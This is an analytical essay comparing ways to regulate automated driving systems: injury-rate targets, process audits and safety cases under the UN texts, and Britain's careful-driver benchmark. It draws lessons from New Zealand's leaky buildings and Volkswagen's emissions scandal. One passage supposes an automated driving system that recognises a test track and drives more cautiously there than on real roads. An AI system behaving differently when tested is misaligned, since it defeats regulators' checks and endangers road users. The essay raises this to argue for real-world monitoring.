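A positive risk balance avoids naming a number. It requires automated driving to cause less harm than the human driving it replaces. The European Commission's test for fully automated vehicles, which compares them with manually driven ones in comparable services and situations, comes close to this. (An exact tie would pass that test but would not be a positive balance.)

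The word "comparable" is essential, as an invented example shows. Suppose human drivers cause 50 injuries per 100 million kilometres on city streets and 10 on motorways, and drive equal distances on each. Their average is 30. An automated fleet causes 60 in the city and 12 on motorways, so it is 20% worse on both. But if it does nine-tenths of its driving on motorways, its average is

0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 60 = 16.8

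This is 44% below the human figure, even though the system would injure more people than a human driver would on either kind of road. A regulator therefore has to compare the system with human drivers on the same kind of road, and probably in the same weather and at the same time of day. Good data on human drivers may not exist for such narrow conditions.

The law could also set a separate injury rate for each group of road users, such as pedestrians, cyclists and people in cars. This protects groups whose high injury rates an overall average can hide, but each group has fewer injuries than the total, so measuring its rate takes more driving.

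Finally, the law could impose a general duty to be safe, without setting a rate, and leave a regulator or court to decide whether a company has met it. In Kaplow's terms, this is a pure standard, which takes little effort to write but a lot to apply.

### Australia's general safety duty

Australia has chosen a general duty. The National Transport Commission's *In-service safety for automated vehicles* (2020) compared three options against a baseline for keeping automated vehicles safe once they are on the road. It recommended placing the duty on the company that certifies that the automated driving system (ADS) can drive safely, which Australian officials call the ADS entity. Executives with influence over safety would have to exercise due diligence.

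Under both of the final options, a single national regulator would enforce the general safety duty. Option 3 would use a Commonwealth (federal) law, and option 4 would use a law that each state and territory applied. The commission preferred option 3 because the Federal Court could then enforce the duty consistently across the country, and a single parliament could pass and maintain the law more efficiently. The consultancy PwC found that option 3 had the highest net benefit, mainly because it seemed least likely to delay the uptake of automated vehicles.

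These are good reasons for one national law, but they apply equally well to a national book of driving rules. The commission had to deal with driving rules anyway, because a programmer can't work out from a general duty to be safe what a vehicle should do at a pedestrian crossing in Queensland. It considered four ways of regulating the driving task, including a national driving code for automated vehicles and a requirement that an ADS "substantially comply" with the road rules of each state and territory. It also included compliance with traffic law among its eleven safety criteria and discussed where more prescriptive rules might be warranted.

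A general duty also works less like an outcome standard than its wording suggests. Australian workplace safety law already has one, which requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable. If a court read a driving duty the same way, a company that ignored a known fault could breach it before anyone was hurt, while a company that had taken every reasonable precaution could injure somebody without breaching it. Such a duty lets the regulator act before an injury and on hazards that nobody listed. But the regulator then has to judge the company's methods, which outcome standards were meant to leave to the company.

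Nobody has yet been able to test the duty in practice. According to the National Transport Commission, ministers agreed in 2022 that the new Automated Vehicle Safety Law would be a Commonwealth law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Insights on autonomous vehicles in Australia* (2025), a law firm's briefing, expected implementation in 2026. In November 2026 Australia's infrastructure department still described the law as in development. Companies are running trials, but current law does not allow the general use of automated vehicles on public roads. (Britain is also still settling its standard, and the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) opened only in June.)

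Under the department's plan, a company will need certification that it has the skills and capacity to keep its ADS safe for the system's whole life. A new regulator will oversee it, and a public register will show which company is responsible for which system. Australia will also adopt the new UN regulation as its technical standard, so the general duty will supplement detailed requirements rather than replace them. The open-ended duty has also been slow to enact. More than six years have passed since the commission's recommendation, although the task is much larger than raising a speed limit in an existing regulation.

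### Experience in other fields

Evidence of how outcome standards work in practice has to come from outside automated driving. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Coglianese warns that people know "surprisingly little" about this and that the standards' supposed superiority remains "largely theoretical". Both businesses and environmental groups have sued the US Environmental Protection Agency despite its flexible rules. Firms have used their freedom to cheat, or to pass a test without serving its purpose. Regulators have also pursued one goal so narrowly that they damaged another. American law, for example, once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults found them hard to open too, so they left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning.

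Coglianese accepts that any kind of regulation can have these problems, but thinks a highly specific goal makes some of them more likely.

May examined building, food, fire and nuclear safety and concluded that accountability for results is the "Achilles' heel" of outcome standards, because observing or predicting results can be expensive or even impossible. May cites research suggesting that an outcome rule may cost less to write, because the drafter needs less technical knowledge, but more to enforce, because the wording is vague and inspectors lack expertise. This bears on the argument that regulators know less than developers, because a regulator that knows too little to prescribe a method may also know too little to judge whether an unfamiliar one will work. That lack of knowledge matters less if the regulator can simply count the results.

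A crash-rate standard would need a reliable figure for what counts as a normal rate, as limits on bacteria in meat did. US inspectors could hold meat plants to a limit on salmonella because studies supported a threshold for each type of food. They could not enforce the E. coli figures because they had no equivalent research.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that took effect in January 1993. The code requires "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside, according to *E2 External moisture*, guidance from the building ministry, MBIE. Builders could comply by using a published method or proposing an "alternative solution". The reform also let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve buildings.

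Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes how, from the mid-1990s, developers went on to build many houses in a Mediterranean style, with no eaves and with flat cladding over a timber frame. Many had no drainage cavity behind the cladding, and from 1995 the timber was often untreated. Wind drove rain into the joints, the water could not get out, and the frames rotted. PwC's consensus estimate was 42,000 failed dwellings, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices.

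The checking was very weak. Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002), in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, found that the law required no inspections during construction. Officials only had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that a building complied. Inspectors concentrated on structural strength because that section of the code came with detailed methods and criteria, and they tended to avoid the vaguer clauses on moisture. For cladding, they relied on product appraisals. The national building research association had done about 26, and the inquiry knew of none that included a specific test for weather penetration, although the code named one. May adds that developers could choose a lenient council area and then a lenient certifier, which led to a "race to the bottom".

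May does not blame the outcome approach itself. Cladding also leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. The Vancouver authorities suspended the method until the building code was updated, while the problem in New Zealand grew for years. Both official inquiries favored keeping the performance-based system.

This defence is persuasive about the cladding but less so about the code. Hunn and colleagues did not regard the councils and certifiers as a "fundamental cause", and they asked for more prescriptive methods within the performance-based system. Inspectors had no way to measure "adequate" when they visited, and the result became visible only years later. The inquiry also noted that large housing companies using tried and tested designs generally did not have these leaks. Familiar methods such as wide eaves had kept water out without anyone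 needing to define the outcome precisely. Some traffic rules may contain similar knowledge, which a manufacturer could discard without realising it.

Layton defends the reform differently, arguing that it may have been worthwhile despite the leaks. The NZ$11.3 billion loss is NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices, and discounting future repairs at 8% a year reduces it to NZ$1.9 billion. Layton then subtracts taxes and the cost of failures that would have happened anyway, adds an amount for buildings other than homes, and reaches NZ$1.43 billion. New Zealand put up buildings worth NZ$77.44 billion between 1993 and 2005, so a productivity gain of about 1.8% would have covered the loss.

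However, Layton discounts the repairs but not the building work. If the work was spread evenly over those years and is discounted at the same rate, the required productivity gain is about 3.5%. Layton also leaves out the harm to residents' health and does not show that productivity rose by either amount. Layton does establish that a very expensive regulatory failure can still come with benefits that critics ignore. That argument would be harder to make to someone injured by an automated vehicle, particularly if the benefits went to other people.

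The case for outcome standards is stronger for vehicles than for houses. A regulator can see a crash immediately, without waiting years as it would for timber to rot. Responsibility is also easier to assign. In New Zealand, owners often found that the builder had gone out of business and they could sue only the council. The Australian commission's list of obligations includes a corporate presence in the country and minimum financial requirements, which should make it harder for a company to leave others to pay.

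### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen evaded a precise outcome standard. US law set a numerical limit on nitrogen oxides from car exhausts and left the engineering to the manufacturer. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* recounts how Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to meet the limit while connected to laboratory monitors. On the road, the engines switched to another mode and emitted more than 40 times the permitted level. The deception lasted nearly seven years and led to a judgment of $14.7 billion.

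American regulators had seen this before, according to Coglianese and Nash's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* in The Regulatory Review. In the 1990s, heavy lorry engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions from more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the open road their computers allegedly readjusted the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive. The article puts the excess pollution at more than a million tons and reports that it may have contributed to over 4,100 premature deaths.

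In both cases the fault lay mainly in the checking. The regulator wanted clean air on real roads but measured emissions in a laboratory, using a test whose details the manufacturer knew in advance. A behaviour rule would have been just as easy to evade, because an ADS could keep a gap of 1.6 seconds whenever its software recognised a test track and one second everywhere else. A rule requiring a particular part would be harder to evade in this way, because an inspector can see whether the part is there. But the freedom to choose the method did make it possible for the engine makers to cheat, and Coglianese and Nash conclude that regulators have to keep looking for evasion after approval.

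Supporters of outcome standards can answer that the remedy is to measure the real outcome. After the scandal, European authorities began testing the emissions of sold vehicles in actual driving, and Feddes wants the same kind of testing for automated vehicles. If regulators measure the injury rate in ordinary traffic, a manufacturer cannot improve its result with software that recognises the test, because there is no separate test. It could still fail to report minor crashes or keep its fleet on easy roads. The rate is also available only after the vehicles have driven a long way. Until then, the regulator has to predict the outcome from tests, simulations and documents, which brings back the problem of software tuned to the test.

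### When the average improves and cyclists are worse off

Critics also object that an average does not show who gets hurt. In a made-up example, human drivers injure 40 people in cars and 10 cyclists over a certain distance, while an ADS driving the same distance on the same roads injures 20 people in cars and 15 cyclists. The total falls from 50 to 35, which easily satisfies a positive risk balance, but injuries to cyclists rise by half.

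Something similar happened with air bags. US regulators first tested them with dummies the size of an average adult man. According to the Regulatory Review essay, air bags that met this standard put children and smaller adults at additional risk, and the government later had to develop a more sophisticated test. May notes a related danger in environmental rules, where an average for a whole area can conceal "hot spots". Similarly, a city's injury rate could fall while the rate in one neighbourhood rose.

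The obvious solution is to require that the ADS injure no group at a higher rate than human drivers do, as well as lowering the total. In the example, the regulator would then refuse the vehicle, and human drivers would injure 15 more people than the ADS would have over the same distance. Whether that is right depends partly on how quickly the manufacturer could fix the problem with cyclists. If the fix takes only a few months, refusal does little harm and gives the company a strong reason to make it. If the problem is very hard, more people in cars will be injured during the delay.

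Someone who both drives and cycles might accept the trade because their overall risk could fall, but a child who cycles to school and rarely travels by car does not have that reason.

The denominator of an injury rate matters too. If automated vehicles frightened people into giving up cycling, injuries to cyclists per kilometre driven could fall even though each remaining cyclist was in more danger. Injuries per kilometre cycled would reveal the increased danger, but manufacturers' records don't show how far people cycle, so a public authority would have to survey this.

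Fixed driving rules also distribute risk among road users. Regulation No. 157 imposes a firm duty to avoid a braking car ahead at every speed, but a firm duty to avoid a crossing pedestrian only up to 60 km/h. That may be reasonable on motorways, where pedestrians are not supposed to be. On city streets, if the rules were detailed for following other cars but only general for passing cyclists, they would favour people in cars, and without injury counts for each group, it might be a long time before anyone noticed.

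## The case for regulating the manufacturer's safety process

Supporters of process regulation argue that a government cannot specify either the driving or the outcome well enough in advance. Driving rules cover only the hazards their drafters thought of, and injury counts would reveal a system's weakness with cyclists only after its vehicles had hit some of them. But before a vehicle reaches the road, officials can examine how the manufacturer concluded that it is safe, and refuse approval if that work is poor.

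An official watching a track test would learn little about where the vehicles had previously braked late, which sensors had been unreliable or which problems the engineers had left for a later version. A process rule requires the company to record these things, act on them and show the records to an auditor, which narrows the gap between what the company and the regulator know.

A duty on the manufacturer's process also continues to apply when the software changes after approval. Under a Dutch proposal of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would check how a company manages its data, model development, changes and monitoring, and would not have to reapprove an AI model after each update. The company could then correct a fault quickly, but a bad update could also reach the road before any official had looked at it.

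The main examples of process regulation are the two UN texts of June 2026, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained the drafts' reduced reliance on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" to the UN vehicle forum in March 2026.

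### What the manufacturer must supply

The manufacturer has to describe the operational design domain. According to Sidley, the description must include geographic limits, types of road and their speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet. The rest of the safety work depends on this description, since a system that never drives in snow needs no evidence about snow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the United States, points out that companies have their own reason to define the domain precisely, because a loose definition gives them more to test.

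The company also needs a safety management system that covers development, production, deployment and use, with periodic internal and external audits. The system starts with a written safety policy. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the authority, or a technical service acting for it, must verify that the policy covers the company's safety principles, the risks of its work on automated driving, its organisational structure, evidence of its commitment to safety, and how it involves staff. Other parts of the system cover risk management and suppliers. An auditor might pick one fault that a test driver reported and follow it through the company's records to see who assessed it, who could have stopped the release and what changed.

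Manufacturers test automated vehicles in simulators, on tracks and on public roads. A simulator can run thousands of versions of one cut-in, including versions too dangerous to stage. A track test uses real brakes and tyres but covers far fewer situations. On public roads, the vehicle meets events that nobody thought to simulate, but engineers cannot repeat them at will. A faulty tyre model would cause the same error in thousands of simulated runs, so the manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible. One way is to perform some manoeuvres both in the simulator and on the track and compare the results.

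The safety case brings this material together by describing the system, explaining how the design deals with hazards, and setting out claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The draft the United States published for comment in January 2026 also required an independent review. The authority then audits the safety management system, assesses the test environments and the safety case, and may run its own tests.

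The manufacturer's duties continue once the vehicles are in use. Each vehicle must store safety-related data, and the company must investigate and report what goes wrong. Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit organisation that tests products, describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. An occurrence can be reportable if it causes an injury that needs "medical attention" or damage that requires a tow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers both thresholds too broad, because they could cover an injury treated with a bandage from a pharmacy, or a minor sensor fault that stops a car from driving.

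### An invented safety case for following distance

The table shows what a small part of a safety case might look like for the hazard of a car ahead braking hard. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 60 km/h on a dry road, the vehicle will not hit a car ahead that is travelling at the same speed and brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared. |
| Argument | The system stays at least 20 metres behind. It begins to brake within 0.8 seconds and slows at 6.5 metres per second squared or more. At those limits it needs 17.3 metres. |
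| Evidence: reaction | In 300 track tests, the slowest reaction took 0.74 seconds. |
| Evidence: braking | With worn brakes and a full load, the weakest stop averaged 6.7 metres per second squared. |
| Evidence: simulation | The vehicle avoided a collision in all 50,000 simulated runs. In 40 manoeuvres repeated on the track, real and simulated stopping distances differed by at most 0.4 metres. |
| Monitoring | Vehicles in use record every reaction slower than 0.8 seconds and every gap that stays below 20 metres for more than two seconds. Engineers review the claim each month. |

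The 17.3 metres come from the braking formula given earlier. The vehicle travels 13.3 metres during its reaction time, and its weaker brakes add another 4 metres. That leaves 2.7 metres to spare, so with brakes at their limit the vehicle would collide only if it took longer than about 0.96 seconds to react.

An assessor has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. If one reaction in 100 were slower than 0.8 seconds, 300 independent tests would have about a 5% chance of including no slow reactions (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The track tests are therefore good evidence that slow reactions are rarer than one in 100, but not that they are rarer than one in 10,000. Whether this is enough depends on how often cars ahead brake so hard and how far the assessor trusts the simulator.

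The assessor should also look for what the fragment leaves out, such as wet roads, a dirty sensor or a car that has just cut in. The manufacturer might answer with more tests, a longer gap or a decision not to drive in heavy rain. If the answers were good, the assessor could accept the 20 metres, although this is below the minimum in UN Regulation No. 157.

Some research supports the monitoring entry. A European Commission paper of October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, reports tests of possible warning signs on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A company that tracks short gaps between vehicles may therefore learn of a problem before a crash, although a threshold that works on one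 dataset may need adjusting for a particular automated system.

### Driving duties without numbers

The UN texts still impose some duties on how the vehicle drives. Under the January draft, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions", and the ADS "shall comply with traffic rules". If it cannot avoid a collision, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". It must also detect and respond to relevant objects, and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. As Sidley notes, the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements, and none of these clauses gives a following distance, a reaction time or a braking rate.

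The collision clause is worded as an absolute rule, but its effect depends heavily on the meaning of "cause". Suppose a vehicle with an ADS brakes hard for a plastic bag, and a car following too closely hits the vehicle from behind. The ADS had no good reason to brake, so an authority would have to decide whether the ADS or the other driver caused the crash. The draft acknowledges in a footnote that causation is hard to analyse. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would prefer a duty to avoid unreasonable risk, partly because it thinks the current wording does not suit US law.

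The definition of "road user" also affects these duties. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), from the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, records that an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Other experts replied that an annex already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour. Some asked whether an ADS would have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question and finished their amendments to both texts in May, a month before the vote.

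The annexes do contain a few numbers. UNECE's *ADS*, a proposed amendment to the global technical regulation, would confirm a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared in one table. But an engineer looking for a minimum gap would have to consult national traffic law or the company's own safety case.

### The guidance document

UN experts have written guidance to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the open clauses in the same way. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) puts the regulatory text in a table beside explanations and examples. Another version from May, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), offers this help "without introducing new obligations", so the guidance cannot add a following distance that the regulation lacks.

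A strict reading of the duty not to disrupt traffic could stop an ADS from joining a motorway, because other drivers may have to adjust their speed to let it in. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British revision that treats this as normal interaction, along with slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn where no signal protects the turn. The guidance gives manufacturers more freedom in comparing an ADS with a competent and careful human driver, since a July revision lets them choose their approach and explain it.

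By September 2026 the experts had dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes to the guidance. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026), the UN working party on automated vehicles then asked the secretariat to send the revised document to the vehicle forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. Some countries had wanted to finish sooner, but others feared that changing the timetable would jeopardise their national consultations. If both texts keep to schedule, Regulation No. 185 will take effect some weeks before the forum adopts the guidance on how to interpret it.

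### Which countries will apply the texts, and when

Regulation No. 185 should take effect at the end of January 2027, six months after the United Nations notified the parties to the 1958 treaty. The treaty has 62 parties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so 13 would have to object to stop the regulation. That seems unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. Any country can still opt out, or accept the regulation but delay applying it.

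After that, countries applying the regulation will recognise each other's approvals. Japan, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union belong to this treaty. Australia does too, but it does not issue type approvals itself, so it will have to rely on other countries' assessments. Type approval does not override national traffic law, and a vehicle with a valid UN approval could not yet drive itself freely on Australian roads.

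The global technical regulation has no common starting date. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted for it under the 1998 treaty, which does not oblige them to recognise one another's decisions. China has already described a national regulation based on the draft. The United States, according to Sidley, "almost certainly will not" write the text into its own regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety management and safety cases, and will take comments until 31 July 2027. An American company that sells only at home may therefore never have to submit a safety case under either text.

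### Unreviewed self-attestation

Consumer Reports supports both safety management systems and safety cases, but fears that without independent checks safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. This fear is reasonable in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Consumer Reports wants the regulator to evaluate the claims itself or require independent experts to do so. It also wants companies to report how far their vehicles drive with the automated system on, because crash counts are hard to interpret without the distance driven.

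Type approval answers much of this criticism, because an authority must assess the safety case before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle. But the checks have gaps. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the January draft did not specify whether the independent reviewer must come from outside the company, and the Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers. A British paper of October 2026 found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no specific provisions for assessing them, as well as assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement.

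Some proposed guidance would also make it easier to pass an audit on paperwork. An earlier version expected companies to develop and maintain competence through structured training. A July proposal replaced that sentence with one about the "existence and maintenance" of training plans. Another proposal replaced "effective communication channels" with the existence of such channels. These changes would make audits more uniform, because two auditors are more likely to agree on whether a plan exists than on whether staff are competent. But a company with good plans and poorly trained engineers might pass.

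The best safeguard is for authorities to check some of the manufacturer's claims on the road. In the case of European approval rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) says an audit is not enough to show that a vehicle obeys another country's traffic rules, and it wants officials to verify this in real driving there. The UN drafts let an authority run confirmatory tests but leave the decision to each country. A country that never runs them will depend much more on the manufacturer's documents.

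### No safety floor, and too much detail

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that process regulation "does not establish a safety performance floor" and depends on the judgement of whoever carries it out. In the invented example, one company might show that slow reactions occur in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, and another in fewer than 1 in 10,000. Both could have excellent procedures and well-organised documents. The UN texts do not specify whether the first company has done enough, so authorities in two countries could disagree.

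Supporters can reply that the general ban on unreasonable risk is a floor, even without a number. A numerical floor can also be very low, as the cut-in formula in Regulation No. 157 is. Someone assessing a safety case can ask why the company did not use better braking software, and withhold approval if there is no good answer. This is an advantage only if the assessor knows that better software exists and the authority is willing to refuse approval.

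The Alliance also considers the process rules too prescriptive. The draft requirements on simulation cover even the qualifications of individual staff, and those on the safety case prescribe a structure that companies may have to reorganise existing work to fit. Extensive documentation can also delay updates, since engineers must revise it whenever they change the software. Small companies would find the cost hardest to bear.

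The objection about staff qualifications is convincing. Comparing simulated braking with real braking is a better way to judge a simulator than checking its operators' certificates. The objection to a common structure is weaker, because an assessor who reads safety cases from ten companies can find missing evidence more easily if all ten follow the same order.

The Alliance also complains that the draft never defines how many test scenarios are "sufficient". This is consistent with its complaint about excessive detail, because it wants the law to specify the required performance exactly and leave the method open. But it also quotes NHTSA's view that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist". That is one of the best arguments for process regulation, because officials can audit a company's methods while researchers work out how to measure the result. The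 Alliance itself urged the United States to vote for the global text.

The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning, not a "definitive validation of this technology". The FIA wants regulators to revise them as evidence from the road builds up. The European Commission has already suggested measurable criteria for reportable occurrences and a plan for recovering from failures that affect a whole fleet.

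Process rules may also discourage candour. In a useful safety case, the company admits what could still go wrong, but in an American lawsuit an injured person's lawyer could obtain that admission and use it against the company. The Alliance therefore wants legal protection for internal safety analyses. Without it, engineers may write down fewer doubts, and the assessor will learn less. But the protection could also deprive an injured person of the clearest evidence that the company knew of the danger. A narrower protection might cover risks that the company disclosed to the regulator and was working to reduce, but not those it concealed or ignored.

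### Whether authorities can judge a safety case

According to the Alliance, no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft requires. Carmakers have an interest in lighter review, so the Alliance's claim is not neutral, but the difficulty is real. An assessor must understand sensors, software, statistics and simulation well enough to find a weakness that the company's engineers missed or played down. Even the small fragment on following distance raised a statistical question that a brake inspector does not normally face. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN workshop on wider use of virtual testing still listed the qualifications of authorities and technical services as unresolved.

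Mutual recognition increases the damage that one weak authority can do. In answer to a question from Switzerland, the British representative explained that the rules on authorities' competence in Regulation No. 185 apply only to authorities that grant approvals, not to those that receive them. A manufacturer could therefore look for the least demanding authority and sell the approved vehicle in many countries, much as New Zealand's developers looked for lenient building certifiers. If one authority certifies the management system and another approves the vehicle type, each may assume that the other has examined the difficult part. Manufacturers' and suppliers' associations have opposed a proposal that one authority should do both, because they expect it to lead to duplicate approvals.

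But mutual recognition also means that not every country needs a full team of experts, because a few strong authorities could assess most vehicles and smaller countries could rely on their assessments. The UN has set up workshops, due to run until November 2028, where authorities can compare how they apply the rules. Other authorities may challenge a lenient authority's reasoning if it comes up there, but the workshops can only recommend changes.

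The assessor's task becomes harder when a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. The invented safety case relied on separate figures for the gap, the reaction time and the braking. An engineer may be able to find the setting in a conventional program that keeps the vehicle 20 metres back, but a single model may have no such setting, so the company has to infer the gap from how the vehicle behaves in tests. The safety case then depends much more on the number and variety of those tests.

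Japan raised this problem in October 2026. It noted that such systems respond flexibly to traffic and rely less on detailed maps, but that investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find the root cause of a crash. That would also weaken in-service monitoring, which depends on the company finding out why something went wrong. Japan proposed that the UN group first identify the issues and then decide whether these systems need separate requirements. The group's next set of draft amendments is due by January 2029.

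## The case for a human-driver benchmark

Supporters of a human-driver benchmark want regulators to judge an ADS by comparing its driving with that of a careful and competent person. A driving examiner works in much the same way, watching how a candidate deals with traffic and deciding whether the driving is good enough, without seeing how the candidate reaches a decision. The regulator would not need a legal following distance, years of crash statistics or an account of what happens inside a single AI model.

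The law already judges human drivers this way. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for whether a human driver is driving safely. Civil courts use a similar test, that of a reasonable driver, which can add to a fixed rule. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission cite a Scottish case in which a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus into the path of a car. The car was doing 50 mph where the limit was 60, but the court held the driver liable for not slowing down at the sight of the stationary bus and not keeping a proper look-out. In another case, a court expected drivers to allow for "the allurement of the ice cream van", as most careful drivers do even though no speed limit requires it.

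### Three candidate standards

Great Britain has put the comparison into law. The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to the law firm CMS's briefing *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Before authorising a vehicle to drive itself on public roads, the transport secretary must be satisfied that it can do so safely and legally. The Act also requires the secretary to publish a statement of safety principles for making that judgement. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

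The Law Commissions had considered three possible standards during their review. An automated vehicle could be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. The Law Commissions therefore recommended that the government choose and publish one.

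The second standard, based on negligence law, is whether a court would hold a person liable for the crash if they had driven as the vehicle did. The Law Commissions regarded this as slightly lower than the first standard, because a careful driver sometimes avoids a crash that nobody would have blamed them for. In their example, most people would swerve to avoid a car coming the wrong way down a motorway, but a court would not blame a driver who failed to.

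The third standard, a positive risk balance, compares automated vehicles with the average human driver. Its weakness is that the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. The Law Commissions argue that most drivers are better than the average. They note that Britain had 153,153 reported road casualties in 2019 and 32.7 million licence holders, so the great majority of drivers had no part in any of them. These figures are weak evidence, because more than 99% of drivers would get through a year without a casualty even if they all had exactly the same risk. Differences between groups, such as the much higher collision rates of new drivers, are better evidence.

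How much safer a careful driver is than the average driver depends on how often careful drivers crash. The Law Commissions cite an American study that attributed 94% of serious crashes to human error, and infer that only 6% involved competent and careful drivers. But careful drivers also misjudge speeds and fail to see cyclists, so some of the 94% must have been ordinary mistakes by good drivers. The careful-driver standard is therefore probably less demanding than the figure suggests.

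### The draft principles of June 2026

The government published its draft statement on 17 June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) sets the standard as equivalent to careful and competent human drivers and describes this as a minimum. The Act would have allowed a higher standard.

Five of the ten principles concern ordinary driving. A self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control at all times, predict and respond to hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, and behave predictably. Three more concern other people. The vehicle should improve road safety for all without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, interact safely with all road users, especially the most vulnerable, and respond safely to the emergency services.

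The last two principles address problems specific to machines. The vehicle should drive itself only within the limits of its design, and its designers should take account of the territory where it will operate. Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", in comparable places and circumstances. This is the closest the draft comes to defining the careful and competent driver.

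None of the principles contains a number, but the first brings in many numbers indirectly because traffic law includes speed limits. The first principle could also conflict with the benchmark, since a careful driver may briefly cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room, or edge through a red light to let an ambulance pass. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the principles, which leaves some room for judgement, but the draft does not explain which should prevail when law-abiding driving and careful driving differ.

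The department gives several reasons for basing the principles on behaviour. Most respondents to its 2025 call for evidence described good driving in terms of behaviour, and officials can test behaviour before a vehicle goes into service. The same principles could later help them judge a collision or decide on a sanction. The department rejected a numerical crash target, mainly because early British fleets will be too small to show whether they have met it.

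The argument assumes, as the department openly states, that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, automated vehicles as a group will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. The vehicles could plausibly be that safe as a group if the tests cover the situations in which people get hurt. Whether the roads become safer also depends on how people use the vehicles. If cheap driverless taxis drew passengers away from trains, road injuries could rise even if the taxis drove very carefully.

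### What the public workshops found

The government also commissioned six workshops, described in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). The researchers held separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. The 84 participants questioned an expert, sorted driving scenarios, and discussed what evidence would convince them that a vehicle was safe.

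People found it easy to describe careful and competent driving, and nearly always described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, leaving space, signalling, and driving at a speed that suits the conditions. Few thought first of casualty rates. Answers also varied by where people lived. Rural participants worried about blind bends, farm machinery and reversing on single-track lanes, while those in Leicester talked more about pedestrians and other road users. One driver wanted the standard to match an advanced driving test, and a driving instructor with 22 years' experience suggested matching an experienced instructor.

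The share of those surveyed who thought "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. The sample was small and not representative of the whole population, and the researchers had shown participants a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one. The rise therefore mostly shows that people like the standard once told it is high. Without that explanation, they disagreed widely about how high it was. A driver in Stirling complained that "there are 15 different opinions about what it means." Some placed it among the top 5% of drivers, while one thought half of all drivers already met it.

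When the researchers asked participants which single kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audit, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. They seemed to care more about who did the judging than about the exact standard, and they distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers.

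### Since the consultation closed

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The next day, the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), supporting the draft but requesting clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) listed congestion and accessibility, as well as road danger, among the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services, so a city may judge such a service on more than how carefully it drives.

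The government does not appear to have published its response yet. The UK government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027.

### Examining a machine

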